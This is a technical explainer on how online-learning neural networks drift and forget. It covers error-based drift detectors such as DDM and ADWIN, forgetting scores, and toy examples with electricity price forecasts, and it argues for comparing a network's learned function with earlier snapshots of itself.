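# Detecting concept drift and catastrophic forgetting in online-learning neural networks by inspecting the learned function

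## Online learning, concept drift and catastrophic forgetting

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training compares the network's outputs with known correct answers and changes the weights to reduce the error. For most networks, training ends before use. In online learning, training continues during use, and each new observation or small batch changes the weights a little.

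An online-learning network can adapt to a changing world, but it can also fail to adapt, or lose something it had learned and still needs. Researchers study the changing world as concept drift and the loss as catastrophic forgetting, and in both fields they judge a network mainly by its errors. They can also inspect the function the network has learned and watch how it changes. This requires distinguishing between changes in the world, the weights and the function.

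### Updating a network one observation at a time

Electricity prices are a convenient example. In a day-ahead market, traders submit bids before noon, and an auction sets a price for each hour of the next day. In *Electricity Price Forecasting*, El Mahtout and Ziel (2026) forecast these 24 prices for Germany–Luxembourg and Spain. Their inputs are earlier prices, expected demand, expected wind and solar output, the prices of gas, oil, coal and carbon permits, and the day of the week. The data run from October 2018 to January 2025 and include a steep peak around August 2022, during the European energy crisis.

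A network that finished its training in 2019 would have processed that peak with weights learned from calmer years. One remedy is to refit the network every day on a long window of recent data. But each day's window differs from the previous one by a single observation, so nearly all of the computation repeats earlier work. Online learning instead starts from yesterday's weights and updates them. Where data arrive quickly, there may be few alternatives. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual constraints on a learner in a stream, including a single pass over each data point, tight limits on memory and a prediction available at any moment.

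Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iPDP*, write the process as f_t → f_{t+1}: the model at time t receives an observation (x_t, y_t) and becomes a slightly different model. For a neural network the step can be one gradient update,

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇ℓ(f(x_t; θ_t), y_t).

Here θ stands for all the weights and ℓ for the loss, which measures the error on this observation. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the update moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate η scales the step.

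Practical systems often depart from this basic form. El Mahtout and Ziel update on a short window of recent observations because they find that updating on only the newest one is typically suboptimal. Salihoglu, Ahmed and Asadi (2025), in *Adaptive Online Learning with LSTM Networks for Energy Price Prediction*, add a check to their California price forecaster. The forecaster makes a prediction, measures the loss when the true prices arrive, and takes a trial gradient step. It keeps the new weights only if they lower the loss on a separate validation set by more than a chosen margin.

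The updated model's mean squared error was about 23% lower than that of a model that stayed fixed after training, but its mean absolute error was only 3.4% lower. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the improvement probably came mostly from the hours with the worst forecasts. The check protects only what the network has learned about conditions covered by the validation set. Salihoglu and colleagues allow that set to be refreshed with recent data, after which the check no longer protects what the network learned about older conditions.

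### Concept drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the joint distribution of the inputs X and the target Y, so that P_t1(X,Y) ≠ P_t2(X,Y) for some times t1 and t2. Since P(X,Y) = P(X)P(Y|X), either factor can change. In virtual drift, P(X) changes, but the target depends on the inputs as before. In real drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now goes with a different target.

A stormy winter brings more hours of high wind output. If a given output still corresponds to the same price as before, the drift is virtual. The energy crisis provides an example of real drift. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) compares day-ahead prices in the stable conditions of 2020 with those of 2022 and reports that the disruption probably weakened or obscured the usual relation between solar generation and price.

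Whether a drift counts as real or virtual depends partly on which inputs the forecaster has chosen. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) notes that the cause may be a hidden variable that nobody measures directly. For a network that does not receive the gas price, a gas price crisis causes real drift, because the same sunshine and demand now go with a higher electricity price. For El Mahtout and Ziel's network, which does receive the gas price, part of the drift is virtual, because the gas price has moved into a range that it had never taken before.

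Virtual drift can still reduce a network's accuracy. Cossu and colleagues describe a "zoom-in" drift, in which the stream concentrates on a region that was rare before. The network had fitted that region only roughly, so its errors rise even though the underlying relation has not changed. In an "expansionary" drift, the stream enters an entirely new region. The network needs an update in both cases, but what it learned before is still correct.

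Some writers reserve "concept drift" for real drift and call virtual drift "data drift", as the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) points out. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms this way. Other writers use "concept drift" for both kinds, so the meaning of a claim that a method detects concept drift depends on the writer's definition.

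Drifts also differ in their course over time:

- Sudden drift replaces one relation with another at once. The German–Austrian–Luxembourg price zone split in October 2018, and a change of market rules like that takes effect on a fixed date.
- Gradual drift has a period of transition. In the definition of *Learning Parameter Distributions to Detect Concept Drift in Data Streams* (2020), the old and the new relation alternate for a while until the new one prevails.
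- Incremental drift moves through intermediate stages. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes it as one relation that evolves continuously, without distinct states before and after.
- Recurring drift brings an earlier relation back. Cabrera Martin and colleagues give the example of fraud patterns that return every year with the big shopping seasons.

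Gradual drift complicates inspecting a network, because for a time there is no single relation that the network should have learned.

### Why new data overwrite old knowledge

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on newer data makes a network lose much of its earlier, still valid knowledge. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) credit McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) with the early work on it. Cossu and colleagues describe a network that learns handwritten digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. Without countermeasures, its accuracy on the earlier digits falls almost to zero.

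A toy model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. It forecasts the price as a + b·s, where s is 1 in a sunny hour and 0 in a dark one. Suppose the price is 20 euros in sunny hours and 30 in dark ones. After a long sunny season, the model has a = 20 and b = 0, which is correct for every hour it has been trained on.

Now a run of dark hours begins. The model forecasts 20, but the price is 30. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5, each update halves the remaining error, so a rises to 25, then 27.5, then 28.75, and approaches 30. The weight b stays at 0 because s is 0 in these hours. But the forecast for a sunny hour is a + b, so it also rises toward 30, although the correct value is still 20. The weights a = 30 and b = −10 would give correct forecasts for both kinds of hour, but the model does not learn them because every update uses a dark hour.

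In a network with many weights and a single output, one small update on a new input x changes the output at an old input x′ by approximately

−η · ℓ′ · ∇f(x′)·∇f(x),

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output at x. The product of the two gradients measures how far the two outputs depend on the same weights. If they share none, it is zero and the old output stays put. Otherwise the old output generally moves, and no term in the expression depends on whether it was correct.

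Storing all knowledge in separate weights would be a poor way to prevent forgetting. In *Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, Aljundi (2019) repeats an old observation that the weight sharing that causes forgetting also lets a network generalise from the examples it has seen. Goodfellow and colleagues give the example of someone who learns Italian after Spanish. Italian is easier to learn because its grammar is similar, but a network that reassigned its units for Spanish verb conjugation to another task would lose part of its Spanish.

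Researchers call the resulting tension the stability–plasticity dilemma. Plasticity is the ability to take in new knowledge and stability is the ability to keep the old, and increasing one tends to reduce the other. Aljundi treats the compromise as a constrained problem, minimising the loss on the new data while letting the loss on each earlier example rise by no more than a small allowance. A common approximation is replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them into the updates. Replaying one stored sunny hour among the dark ones would move the toy model towards a = 30 and b = −10.

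All of this assumes that the old answers are still right. When they are not, stored examples pull the network back towards a relation that no longer holds. Cossu and colleagues warn that the conflicting signals can prevent training from converging. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) also finds that methods designed to retain knowledge perform poorly once that knowledge becomes outdated.

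According to Cossu and colleagues, continual learning researchers have rarely studied real drift, while data stream researchers have focused on quick adaptation, with little concern for what the model forgets.

### Weights, learned function and target function

The learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the network computes at a given moment. It is distinct from the weights, which determine it, and from the target function, which is the relation the network should learn.

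Different weights can give exactly the same learned function. The nonlinear part of El Mahtout and Ziel's model has one hidden layer:

NN(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Each hidden unit has a row in W₁, an entry in b₁ and a column in W₂, and σ applies the same nonlinearity to every unit. Swapping the rows, entries and columns of any two units therefore changes many weights but no forecasts. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which give the same forecasts. With the particular σ in this model, doubling a unit's row in W₁ and entry in b₁ while halving its column in W₂ also leaves every forecast unchanged.

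The full model also has a direct linear path from inputs to outputs. El Mahtout and Ziel acknowledge that the hidden layer can learn linear relations too, so the data do not determine how much of a linear effect each part learns. They mention a technique that would make the linear coefficients interpretable again, but do not use it because their aim is accuracy. The solar coefficient in the direct path therefore does not by itself give the effect of solar output on the forecast.

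Conversely, a small change in the weights can severely alter the output of a shallow network, according to evidence Aljundi cites. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor guide to how far the learned function has changed. Comparing outputs on the same inputs is safer, as is replacing the network with a surrogate (a readable formula or decision tree).

Nobody knows the target function in a market. Forecasters see only individual, noisy prices for the conditions that occurred. The gap between the learned function and the target function can be measured for every input only in a synthetic test, where the experimenter wrote the rule. The toy model shows why this gap can stay hidden. After the sunny season, its learned function gave 20 for all hours and the target function gave 20 or 30, yet the two agreed on every observation in the stream.

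### Outdated and still valid knowledge

In a variant of the toy example, an energy crisis during the dark season abolishes the discount for sunny hours, so every hour costs 30. The stream contains the same dark hours at the same price as before, so the updates are the same and the model again ends with a = 30 and b = 0. This time its forecast for sunny hours is correct.

If sunny hours still cost 20, the model has forgotten something valid, but if they now cost 30, it has adapted by dropping something outdated. The weights, the learned function and the record of errors are the same in both cases, and only the target function differs.

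Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, formalise this distinction for image classifiers whose categories people redefine. They divide the possible inputs into an affected region, where the old and new rules assign different labels, and an unaffected region, where the old knowledge remains valid. A good update changes the classifier's labels throughout the affected region and nowhere else. They also prove that if the same images occur under both rules, unlabelled images cannot reveal which rule is in force, so when the two rules are equally likely, no statistical test can identify the current one with more than 50% accuracy.

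The theorem concerns inputs without labels. In an electricity market, the true prices arrive a day later, but only for the kinds of hour that occur. During a dark season, the stream contains no evidence about the price of sunny hours, so for those hours the forecaster is as badly placed as the classifier with its unlabelled images.

Someone therefore has to specify what the network should retain. Lamaakal and colleagues give their system descriptions of the old and revised categories, along with a few examples labelled under the revision. An electricity analyst might reason that abundant solar power should still lower prices, and treat it as a fault if the learned function no longer shows that effect. Inspecting the network alone cannot establish whether the analyst is right.

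The word "forgetting" does not always carry this distinction. Lamaakal and colleagues, for example, write of both harmful and desirable forgetting. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026) proposes deliberately removing the influence of outdated data and then training on new data, which takes less computation than retraining from scratch. This removal is part of adaptation only if the network then learns the relation that now holds, because losing the old relation does not in itself bring the network closer to the new one.

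An outdated relationship can also become valid again. After the peak of 2022, German prices gradually returned to their usual range. If the older link between sunshine and price returned with them, a forecaster that had discarded it during the crisis would have had to learn it again.

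## What error rates miss when a network keeps learning

When the toy forecaster dropped the discount for sunny hours, its error record was the same whether it had forgotten something valid or adapted to a new price. Most monitoring of online-learning networks nevertheless relies on error records. These come from test-then-train, or prequential, evaluation, which Cabrera Martin and colleagues describe as using each observation first to test the network and then to train it.

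### Drift detectors that monitor the error

A drift detector is a statistical test that raises an alarm when a sequence of numbers changes. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, applies such a test to a classifier's error rate. It counts each prediction as right or wrong and proceeds as follows:

1. After i observations, compute the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard deviation, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
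2. Whenever p_i + s_i reaches a new low, store the two values as p_min and s_min.
3. If p_i + s_i rises to p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start collecting examples.
4. If it rises to p_min + 3s_min, declare a drift and train a new model on the examples collected since the warning.

DDM assumes that a learner's error rate falls as the learner receives more examples from a stable source, so a clear rise suggests that the source has changed. If the error rate falls again after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

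If a classifier is wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 observations, the alarm threshold is about 12.8%. If it then starts making errors 30% of the time, the overall error rate needs about 100 more observations to reach the threshold. After 10,000 stable observations, it would need about 300, because the larger number of earlier observations dilutes the new errors.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM with a small neural network, among other learners, on artificial data. In one test, the points above and below a sine curve abruptly swapped classes. The network's final error rate was 48.9% without DDM, which is close to chance, and 1.9% with it. When the classes changed gradually, DDM made little difference (23.3% against 22.5%).

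They also used data from the electricity market of New South Wales, with a decision tree that predicted whether the price would be above or below its recent average. On the last day of data, the tree's error rate was 10.4% with DDM and 18.7% when it trained on the whole history. But nobody knows whether or when the relation in these data drifted, so the result shows that DDM selected useful training data, but not that its alarms were correct.

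After an alarm, DDM discards the old model. That was appropriate for the sine curve, where the old classification had become wrong everywhere. But if the old relation still held for inputs that had merely stopped occurring, the new model would not include it.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, comes from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It keeps a window of recent values and lets the window grow while they remain stable. At each step it considers ways to cut the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁ values. If the means of the two parts differ by more than a bound, ADWIN drops older values. For values between 0 and 1, the bound is

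ε_cut = √( (1/(2m)) · ln(4n/δ) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

In ADWIN, δ limits the probability of a false alarm. With δ = 0.05 and a window of 1,000 values split in half, the means of the two halves must differ by about 0.15 for ADWIN to detect a change. With 10,000 values, a difference of about 0.05 is enough. ADWIN can therefore detect small changes, but only after many observations.

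ADWIN accepts any bounded sequence of numbers, such as the losses of a price forecaster or explanations of the network's predictions, whereas DDM needs predictions that are either right or wrong. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on ADWIN's false alarms and missed changes, but these limits concern the mean of the monitored sequence. If that sequence is the error, they do not cover changes in the network that leave the error unchanged.

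### The forgetting score

Continual learning researchers measure forgetting with separate tests on old material. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, assume that a classifier learns a series of tasks and that each task has its own held-out test set. Let a_{l,j} be the accuracy on task j after training on task l. The forgetting score for task j after training on task k is

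f = max a_{l,j} − a_{k,j}, with the maximum over all l from 1 to k − 1.

The forgetting score for an old task is the network's best past accuracy on that task minus its present accuracy. For example, if accuracy on the first task is 0.7 after the first round of training, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after later rounds, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An older measure subtracts the final accuracy from the first one and gives 0.2, which leaves out the improvement from 0.7 to 0.8 before the decline. A negative score means that later training helped with the old task.

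Chaudhry and colleagues pair this with a score for intransigence, the inability to learn something new. To compute it, they train a reference model on the data from all tasks so far, then subtract the online learner's accuracy on the newest task from the reference model's accuracy on the same task. The two scores correspond to the two sides of the stability–plasticity dilemma.

These scores measure losses that the stream error can miss, but someone has to divide the stream into tasks and keep labelled examples from each one. The labels also have to remain valid, because after a real drift the scores count correct adaptation as forgetting.

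### An illustration: a learner that loses x²

In a hypothetical example, a learner can represent any function of the form a + bx + cx². The target is x², the inputs are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and the learner has fitted the target exactly. Then a virtual drift narrows the inputs to the range from 0 to 0.2, while the target remains x². On this short range, x² is almost straight, and the learner settles on the best straight line, 0.2x − 0.0067.

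An exact fit to noise-free data produces no error, so the data alone would not change the weights. But many training procedures include weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero unless fitting the data requires otherwise. The best straight line has a mean squared error of 0.0056 on the full range but 0.000009 on the narrow range, about 600 times smaller, so even mild weight decay could remove most of the curvature. The example simplifies this by assuming that the curvature vanishes completely.

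The table shows the learner through this drift and two later changes. Both error columns give the mean squared error against the target at that stage.

| Stage | Inputs | Target | Learned function | Error on the stream | Error on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any drift | [0, 1] | x² | x² | 0 | 0 |
| After the inputs narrow | [0, 0.2] | x² | 0.2x − 0.0067 | 0.000009 | 0.1165 |
| When the old inputs return | [0, 1] | x² | 0.2x − 0.0067 | 0.1165 | 0.1165 |
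| After relearning | [0, 1] | x² | x² | 0 | 0 |
| When the target changes | [0, 1] | 1 − x² | x² | 0.4667 | 0.4667 |
| After adaptation | [0, 1] | 1 − x² | 1 − x² | 0 | 0 |

While the inputs stay in a narrow range, the stream error barely changes. With the bound given above and δ = 0.05, ADWIN would need a window of about 800 billion observations to distinguish an average error of 0.000009 from zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would hide the difference further, because the mean squared error would rise only from 0.0025 to 0.002509. Meanwhile, the coefficient of x² has gone from 1 to 0, and for x = 1 the learner now predicts 0.19 instead of 1.

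*Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2020) calls error on current data from the stream "tracking error" and error on a fixed reference distribution "reference error". In the second row of the table, the tracking error is negligible and the reference error is large.

When the old inputs return, the stream error jumps to 0.1165 and a detector can raise an alarm, but this is long after the network forgot the function on those inputs. The target has been x² throughout, so the jump comes from forgetting rather than concept drift.

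The change to 1 − x² is a real drift, and the monitor works well here. The error jumps to 0.4667 and returns to zero as the learner adapts. But the initial jump would have been the same if the target had moved up by 0.683 everywhere, to x² + 0.683, which still rises with x, whereas 1 − x² falls. After adaptation, the learned formula distinguishes the two changes, because the coefficient of x² changes sign in the first case and only the constant changes in the second.

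The formula describes the new relation only over the range of inputs the stream has supplied since the change. If the target had changed to 1 − x² while the inputs were still below 0.2, the learner would have moved to about 1.0067 − 0.2x. An analyst reading that formula would see that the slope had reversed but could not infer the curve beyond 0.2.

### What a change in the error can mean

In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) show mathematically that the error can change while the best available model stays the same. For example, if the labels become noisier, every model makes more errors and retraining does not help. The old model's error can also stay level even though a better model now exists, if the relation between inputs and labels changes just as the noise decreases.

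They also prove that a rise in the old model's error occurs exactly when retraining would improve performance, provided that the lowest achievable error stays constant and the learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal model given enough data. The first condition is hard to meet in an electricity market, because a crisis can change how prices depend on supply and also make prices harder to predict.

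Error can spike and then recover even when the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Hinder and colleagues give an example in which the label is positive when two inputs, x₁ and x₂, have the same sign. At first the stream contains only negative values of x₁, so a classifier with a straight boundary learns to answer "positive" when x₂ is negative. Later the stream contains only positive values of x₁, and the classifier has to learn the opposite rule. Its error spikes and recovers as it would after a real drift, although the target has not changed.

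A more flexible model could represent both halves of this problem, but online training might still make it forget one of them. Hinder and colleagues conclude that, for model classes such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, virtual drift never makes it necessary to discard old data. However, the toy forecaster and the x² learner could also represent their whole target, and online training still erased part of what they had learned.

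In their experiments, virtual drift alone significantly lowered the accuracy of eight kinds of classifier on nearly all the benchmark datasets. The only neural network among the eight was a perceptron, which has no hidden layer, so these experiments confirm the general point but don't measure how large the effect is in deep networks.

### Forgetting that appears when old digits return

*Towards Neural Network Patching* (Kauschke and Lehmann, 2019) gives an example with deep networks and a stream of 70,000 handwritten digits. The first 35,000 images are upright. The next 20,000 are flipped vertically and horizontally, which turns them upside down. The last 15,000 are upright again.

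One study compared three ways to adapt a network that already recognises upright digits. The first retrains all of its weights, and the second retrains only the later layers. The third, called patching, leaves the original network unchanged and adds two smaller ones, an error estimator and a patch network. The error estimator predicts whether the original network will misclassify an image. If it predicts an error, the patch network classifies the image instead, using activations from inside the original network.

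All three systems adapted to the flipped digits and suffered about equally from catastrophic forgetting when the upright digits returned. The stream contained no upright digits during the flipped period, so the stream error could not reveal this forgetting as it happened.

The result for patching is surprising because the original network still had all its weights. The forgetting occurred in the error estimator, which decides when to use that network. While the stream was flipped, the estimator trained on images that the original network mostly got wrong, and it then sent upright digits to the patch as well. Inspecting the original network alone would not have revealed this, so in a system with several parts one has to examine the function they compute together.

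Kauschke and Lehmann solved the problem with replay, training the estimator on an equal mix of stored upright digits and new images. The system could then use the original network as soon as upright digits returned, though its accuracy on flipped digits was slightly lower. The stored digits had labels, so testing on them could also have revealed the forgetting before the second change.

The experiment does not completely separate virtual from real drift, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6. For those two digits, some of what the network had learned was wrong while the images were flipped and became right again afterwards.

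### Using a drift detector to prevent forgetting

Monitoring the error can still help prevent forgetting if a new task makes the error rise. Gunasekara, Gomes and colleagues built ODIN on this idea in *Adaptive Neural Networks for Online Domain Incremental Continual Learning*. ODIN trains an image classifier on a stream and runs ADWIN on the classifier's loss. When ADWIN detects a rise, ODIN treats this as the start of a new task, stores a frozen copy of the classifier and continues to train the original. To classify a new image, ODIN uses a separate model to estimate which task the image belongs to and weights the stored copies' votes accordingly.

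A frozen copy cannot forget, but ODIN has to make it before the classifier starts training on a new task. Gunasekara and colleagues note that if the new task resembles the previous one, the loss may not rise. ODIN then makes no copy, and training on the new task can overwrite what the classifier learned from the old one. When the loss does rise, ADWIN takes time to detect it, and by then the classifier has probably trained on part of the new task.

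The experimenters tested ODIN on three image datasets, two of which presented the same pictures at four rotations. When they gave ODIN the task boundaries, its average accuracy after the last task was 0.63 and its average forgetting was 0.03. When ODIN had to detect the boundaries with ADWIN, accuracy fell to 0.55 and forgetting rose to 0.14. The difference was largest on photographs of objects from eleven recording sessions, where forgetting rose from 0.01 to 0.17. On one of the rotated datasets, having to detect the boundaries made almost no difference.

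Running ADWIN on the loss was useful but a poor substitute for knowing the task boundaries. The experimenters could measure the remaining forgetting because they had a labelled test set for every task. In deployment, ODIN would have only the loss, from which ADWIN had failed to detect some boundaries properly.

### The argument for inspecting the function

The case for looking at the learned function starts from the limits of the stream error.

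*Stream error covers only the inputs that currently occur*, because test-then-train tests the network on each input as it arrives. In the x² illustration and the digit experiment, the network lost knowledge about inputs that were absent from the stream, and the error reflected the loss only when those inputs returned.

*Stream error requires labels.* In the electricity market, labels arrive within a day, but elsewhere they may arrive much later or not at all. Laanen (2024) points out in *Concept Drift Detection Using the Distance to the Decision Boundary* that a detector based on errors can react only after performance has declined. Laanen instead measured how far misclassified inputs lie from the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. A well-trained network should make most of its mistakes near the boundary, and after a drift they should appear farther away.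 On two synthetic datasets, this measure produced fewer false alarms on average than the error rate, but it was not consistently faster and took more computation. It also needs labels to identify which inputs the network misclassified.

A change in stream error shows that something changed but doesn't identify the cause, because more noise, new inputs and a reversed relation can all raise the error. A detector that compares new inputs with old ones needs no labels and would flag the narrowed inputs in the illustration. But it would raise the same alarm whether the learner had kept x² or lost it.

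We can evaluate the learned function at any time and on any input, without labels. This lets us check what the network now predicts for conditions absent from the stream, and whether those predictions have changed. This suggests that inspecting the function can reveal changes that the stream error misses.

This conclusion is sound, but a retained labelled test set would catch the forgetting in the illustration without anyone inspecting a formula. Five saved examples, at x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, would be enough. After the learner settled on the straight line, its mean squared error on them would be 0.17 instead of 0. One saved sunny hour would be enough for the toy electricity forecaster. Where such examples exist and their labels are still valid, testing on them takes less work than translating a network into a formula, and the result is easier to interpret.

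Inspection therefore has to add something that a retained test set cannot, as it can, for example, when the old data are gone. Gunasekara and colleagues note that privacy requirements in clinical settings can rule out storing old examples for replay, and the same requirements could rule out keeping a test set. An analyst who knows the former input range could still evaluate the x² learner over that range. Choosing suitable inputs without the old data is much harder for medical images.

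Error rates can also miss a change when labels arrive late. Comparing the network with a snapshot of itself from last week on the same inputs requires no labels, so it could show that the forecast for sunny hours had moved from 20 to 30 euros before the next sunny hour arrived. Someone would still have to judge whether the move was right.

Inspection also helps when it matters how the learned function changed. On a test set with the old labels, the learner that adapted to 1 − x² would have an error of 0.4667, and so would a learner that had wrongly drifted up to x² + 0.683. An analyst could check the two formulas against other knowledge, such as whether a larger x should now lower the target.

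## Comparing a network with its earlier self

The simplest way to inspect a learned function is to compare it with an earlier version of itself. An analyst saves a snapshot of the network, lets online learning continue, and later runs both versions on the same reference inputs. The average difference between their outputs is the function distance,

D_P(f_t, f_s) = E_{x∼P} |f_t(x) − f_s(x)|,

where f_s is the function of the snapshot, f_t is the current function, and P is the distribution that supplies the reference inputs. In practice the expectation is an average over a finite set of inputs. The calculation uses no labels.

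Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) gave an early statement of the idea in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*. They argue that the goal of training is to find a good function, although most methods measure and restrict changes in the weights. Their version of the distance squares the differences, so large changes count for more. They found that a few hundred inputs are usually enough to estimate it to within a few percent, though comparing networks one training pass apart took nearly 1,000.

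Some distance between a network and its earlier snapshot is normal. When Benjamin and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its test error levelled off after about 60 passes through the data, but its function kept changing. An analyst therefore needs to know how much a network's function usually changes during a stable period. The distance also depends on the snapshot's age. A forecast that rises by 0.1 euros a day looks stable compared with yesterday's snapshot, but it is 10 euros higher than in a snapshot from 100 days ago.

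### Old inputs and current inputs

The choice of P determines which changes the distance can detect. For the learner that lost x², the distance from its earlier self is only 0.0026 on the narrow range of current inputs, but 0.24 on the full range it used to receive. The distance is therefore worth computing twice, once on inputs stored from earlier conditions and once on recent inputs from the stream. In the table, "moved" means the outputs changed more than they do in a quiet period.

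| Where the outputs moved | What this suggests | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| On neither set | The network has kept its function for both kinds of input | Whether it should have changed, since a network that fails to adapt gives the same result |
| On current inputs only | The network has adjusted to current conditions and kept its earlier outputs elsewhere | Whether the adjustment is an improvement, and whether the earlier outputs are still right |
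| On old inputs only | Training on current inputs has altered the outputs for conditions now absent, a warning sign of forgetting | Whether the earlier outputs were still valid |
| On both sets | The network has changed broadly, as it might after a real drift | Whether it adapted everywhere, or adapted to current inputs and forgot the old ones |

The stream error can resolve some of the doubt about current inputs. If the error has risen but the outputs on current inputs haven't changed, the network is probably failing to adapt, or the labels have become noisier. The stream error doesn't resolve the doubt about old inputs. For example, the toy electricity forecaster's predictions rose from 20 to 30 euros for both dark and sunny hours, which puts it in the last row whether sunny hours still cost 20 euros or now cost 30.

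An identity in Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, shows exactly what is missing. Let L be half the mean squared error on the old inputs, r the snapshot's error on an input (its output minus the correct value), and Δf the change in output since the snapshot. Expanding ½(r + Δf)² − ½r² and averaging gives

ΔL = E[Δf · r] + ½ E[(Δf)²].

The second term is half the squared function distance, so it is never negative and can be computed without labels. The first term needs labels and is negative when the outputs moved towards the correct values.

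For sunny hours in the toy example, Δf is 10. If these hours still cost 20 euros, the snapshot was right, so r is 0 and the loss rises by 50. If they now cost 30, r is −10 and the first term is −100, so the loss falls by 50. The function distance is the same in both cases.

The identity also implies that function distance measures forgetting exactly if the snapshot was correct on the old inputs and its answers are still valid, because r is then zero and the increase in loss equals the second term. In that case, any change in the network's outputs on those inputs is forgetting, but its outputs on other inputs can change freely. This holds for any architecture and training procedure.

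Inputs that the network trained on can make the comparison misleading, because the network may have memorised some of the noise in their labels. Störk points out that an update can raise the loss on these inputs while improving the function on fresh data, in which case part of the measured forgetting is only memorised noise being forgotten. Observations held back from training make better reference inputs.

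### Why distance between weights is a poor substitute

Comparing two sets of weights requires no reference inputs, but the distance between them doesn't reliably show how much a network has forgotten. When the toy forecaster forgot the price of sunny hours, its weights moved a distance of 10, from a = 20 and b = 0 to a = 30 and b = 0. The weights that would have been correct for both kinds of hour, a = 30 and b = −10, are about 14 from the starting weights. That larger change would have preserved the price of sunny hours, because the changes in a and b cancel in those hours.

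A distance between weights can account for such cancellation if it includes information about the old inputs. Störk considers a network in which fixed earlier layers convert each input into a list of features φ(x) and only the final linear layer learns. If the final weights change by Δ, the output changes by Δᵀφ(x), and the mean squared change on old inputs is ΔᵀΣΔ, where Σ is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over those inputs. Changes in directions that the old inputs never activate add nothing to this quantity. On a sequence of five digit-classification tasks with fixed features, half of this quantity predicted the measured forgetting with a correlation of 0.999.

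When all layers learn, the features change and the formula becomes less reliable. The correlation stayed around 0.93 to 0.95 in shallow networks trained with moderate steps, but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in deeper ones. Störk restored it to 1.00 by evaluating the old task's loss at several points between the old and new weights, which again requires the old data.

Benjamin and colleagues compared the distance between weights with the distance between functions by training the same network three times on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, each time from different random weights. The weights started far apart and moved still farther apart, but the functions started almost the same, followed nearly the same path at first and separated only late in training. Each network reached about 50% accuracy on test images.

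In a single training run, a weight change of a given size usually changed the function more in early passes than in late ones. For most of training, passes that changed the weights more tended to change the function less. A monitor based on weights could therefore raise false alarms and miss real changes in the function.

Researchers can also compare changes in a network's outputs with changes in its weights by restricting each during training. Benjamin and colleagues trained a network on eight versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels in a different random order. They stored 1,024 earlier images with the network's outputs on them, and added a penalty for moving away from those outputs. This preserved accuracy on the first version better than retraining on the same images did, and better than elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered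 for earlier tasks. But Synaptic Intelligence, which also protects important weights, did better still, so weights can carry enough information to prevent forgetting in some settings.

In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026), a network learned digits two at a time, using one shared set of outputs for all tasks. EWC and Synaptic Intelligence, which penalize changes to weights, performed no better than training without any penalty, while methods that restrict the function improved the results substantially.

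The proposed explanation is that forgetting is concentrated in a few directions of the output space. Without a penalty, the outputs moved by 305.1 in ten vulnerable directions and by 142.8 in the rest. EWC lowered these figures by 14% and 35%, respectively, so it mostly reduced changes that mattered less. A penalty aimed at the vulnerable directions cut the change there to 2.0 and left the rest at 146.7. Function distance averages over all output directions, so it can fall without much reduction in forgetting.

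### Recent uses of function distance

For networks that output probabilities, researchers often replace the average difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Störk shows that this is the natural replacement for classifiers because, if a classifier has fully learned an old task and trains with the usual cross-entropy loss, forgetting equals the average KL divergence between its old and new predictions on the old inputs.

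Probabilities also show gradual changes that are not visible in accuracy, which changes only when a different class becomes the most probable. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) examined 31 cases in which a classifier's accuracy on an earlier class had fallen to exactly 0%. Measures computed from the classifier's output probabilities still varied considerably among these cases, so some classes were closer to recovery than others. At least one of these measures, the rank of the true label, requires labels, unlike a comparison with a snapshot.

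In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained large language models and robot-control models on new tasks with either supervised examples or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. The two methods reached similar performance on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better. The researchers report that the KL divergence between the original and updated models, measured on inputs from the new task, determines the degree of forgetting.

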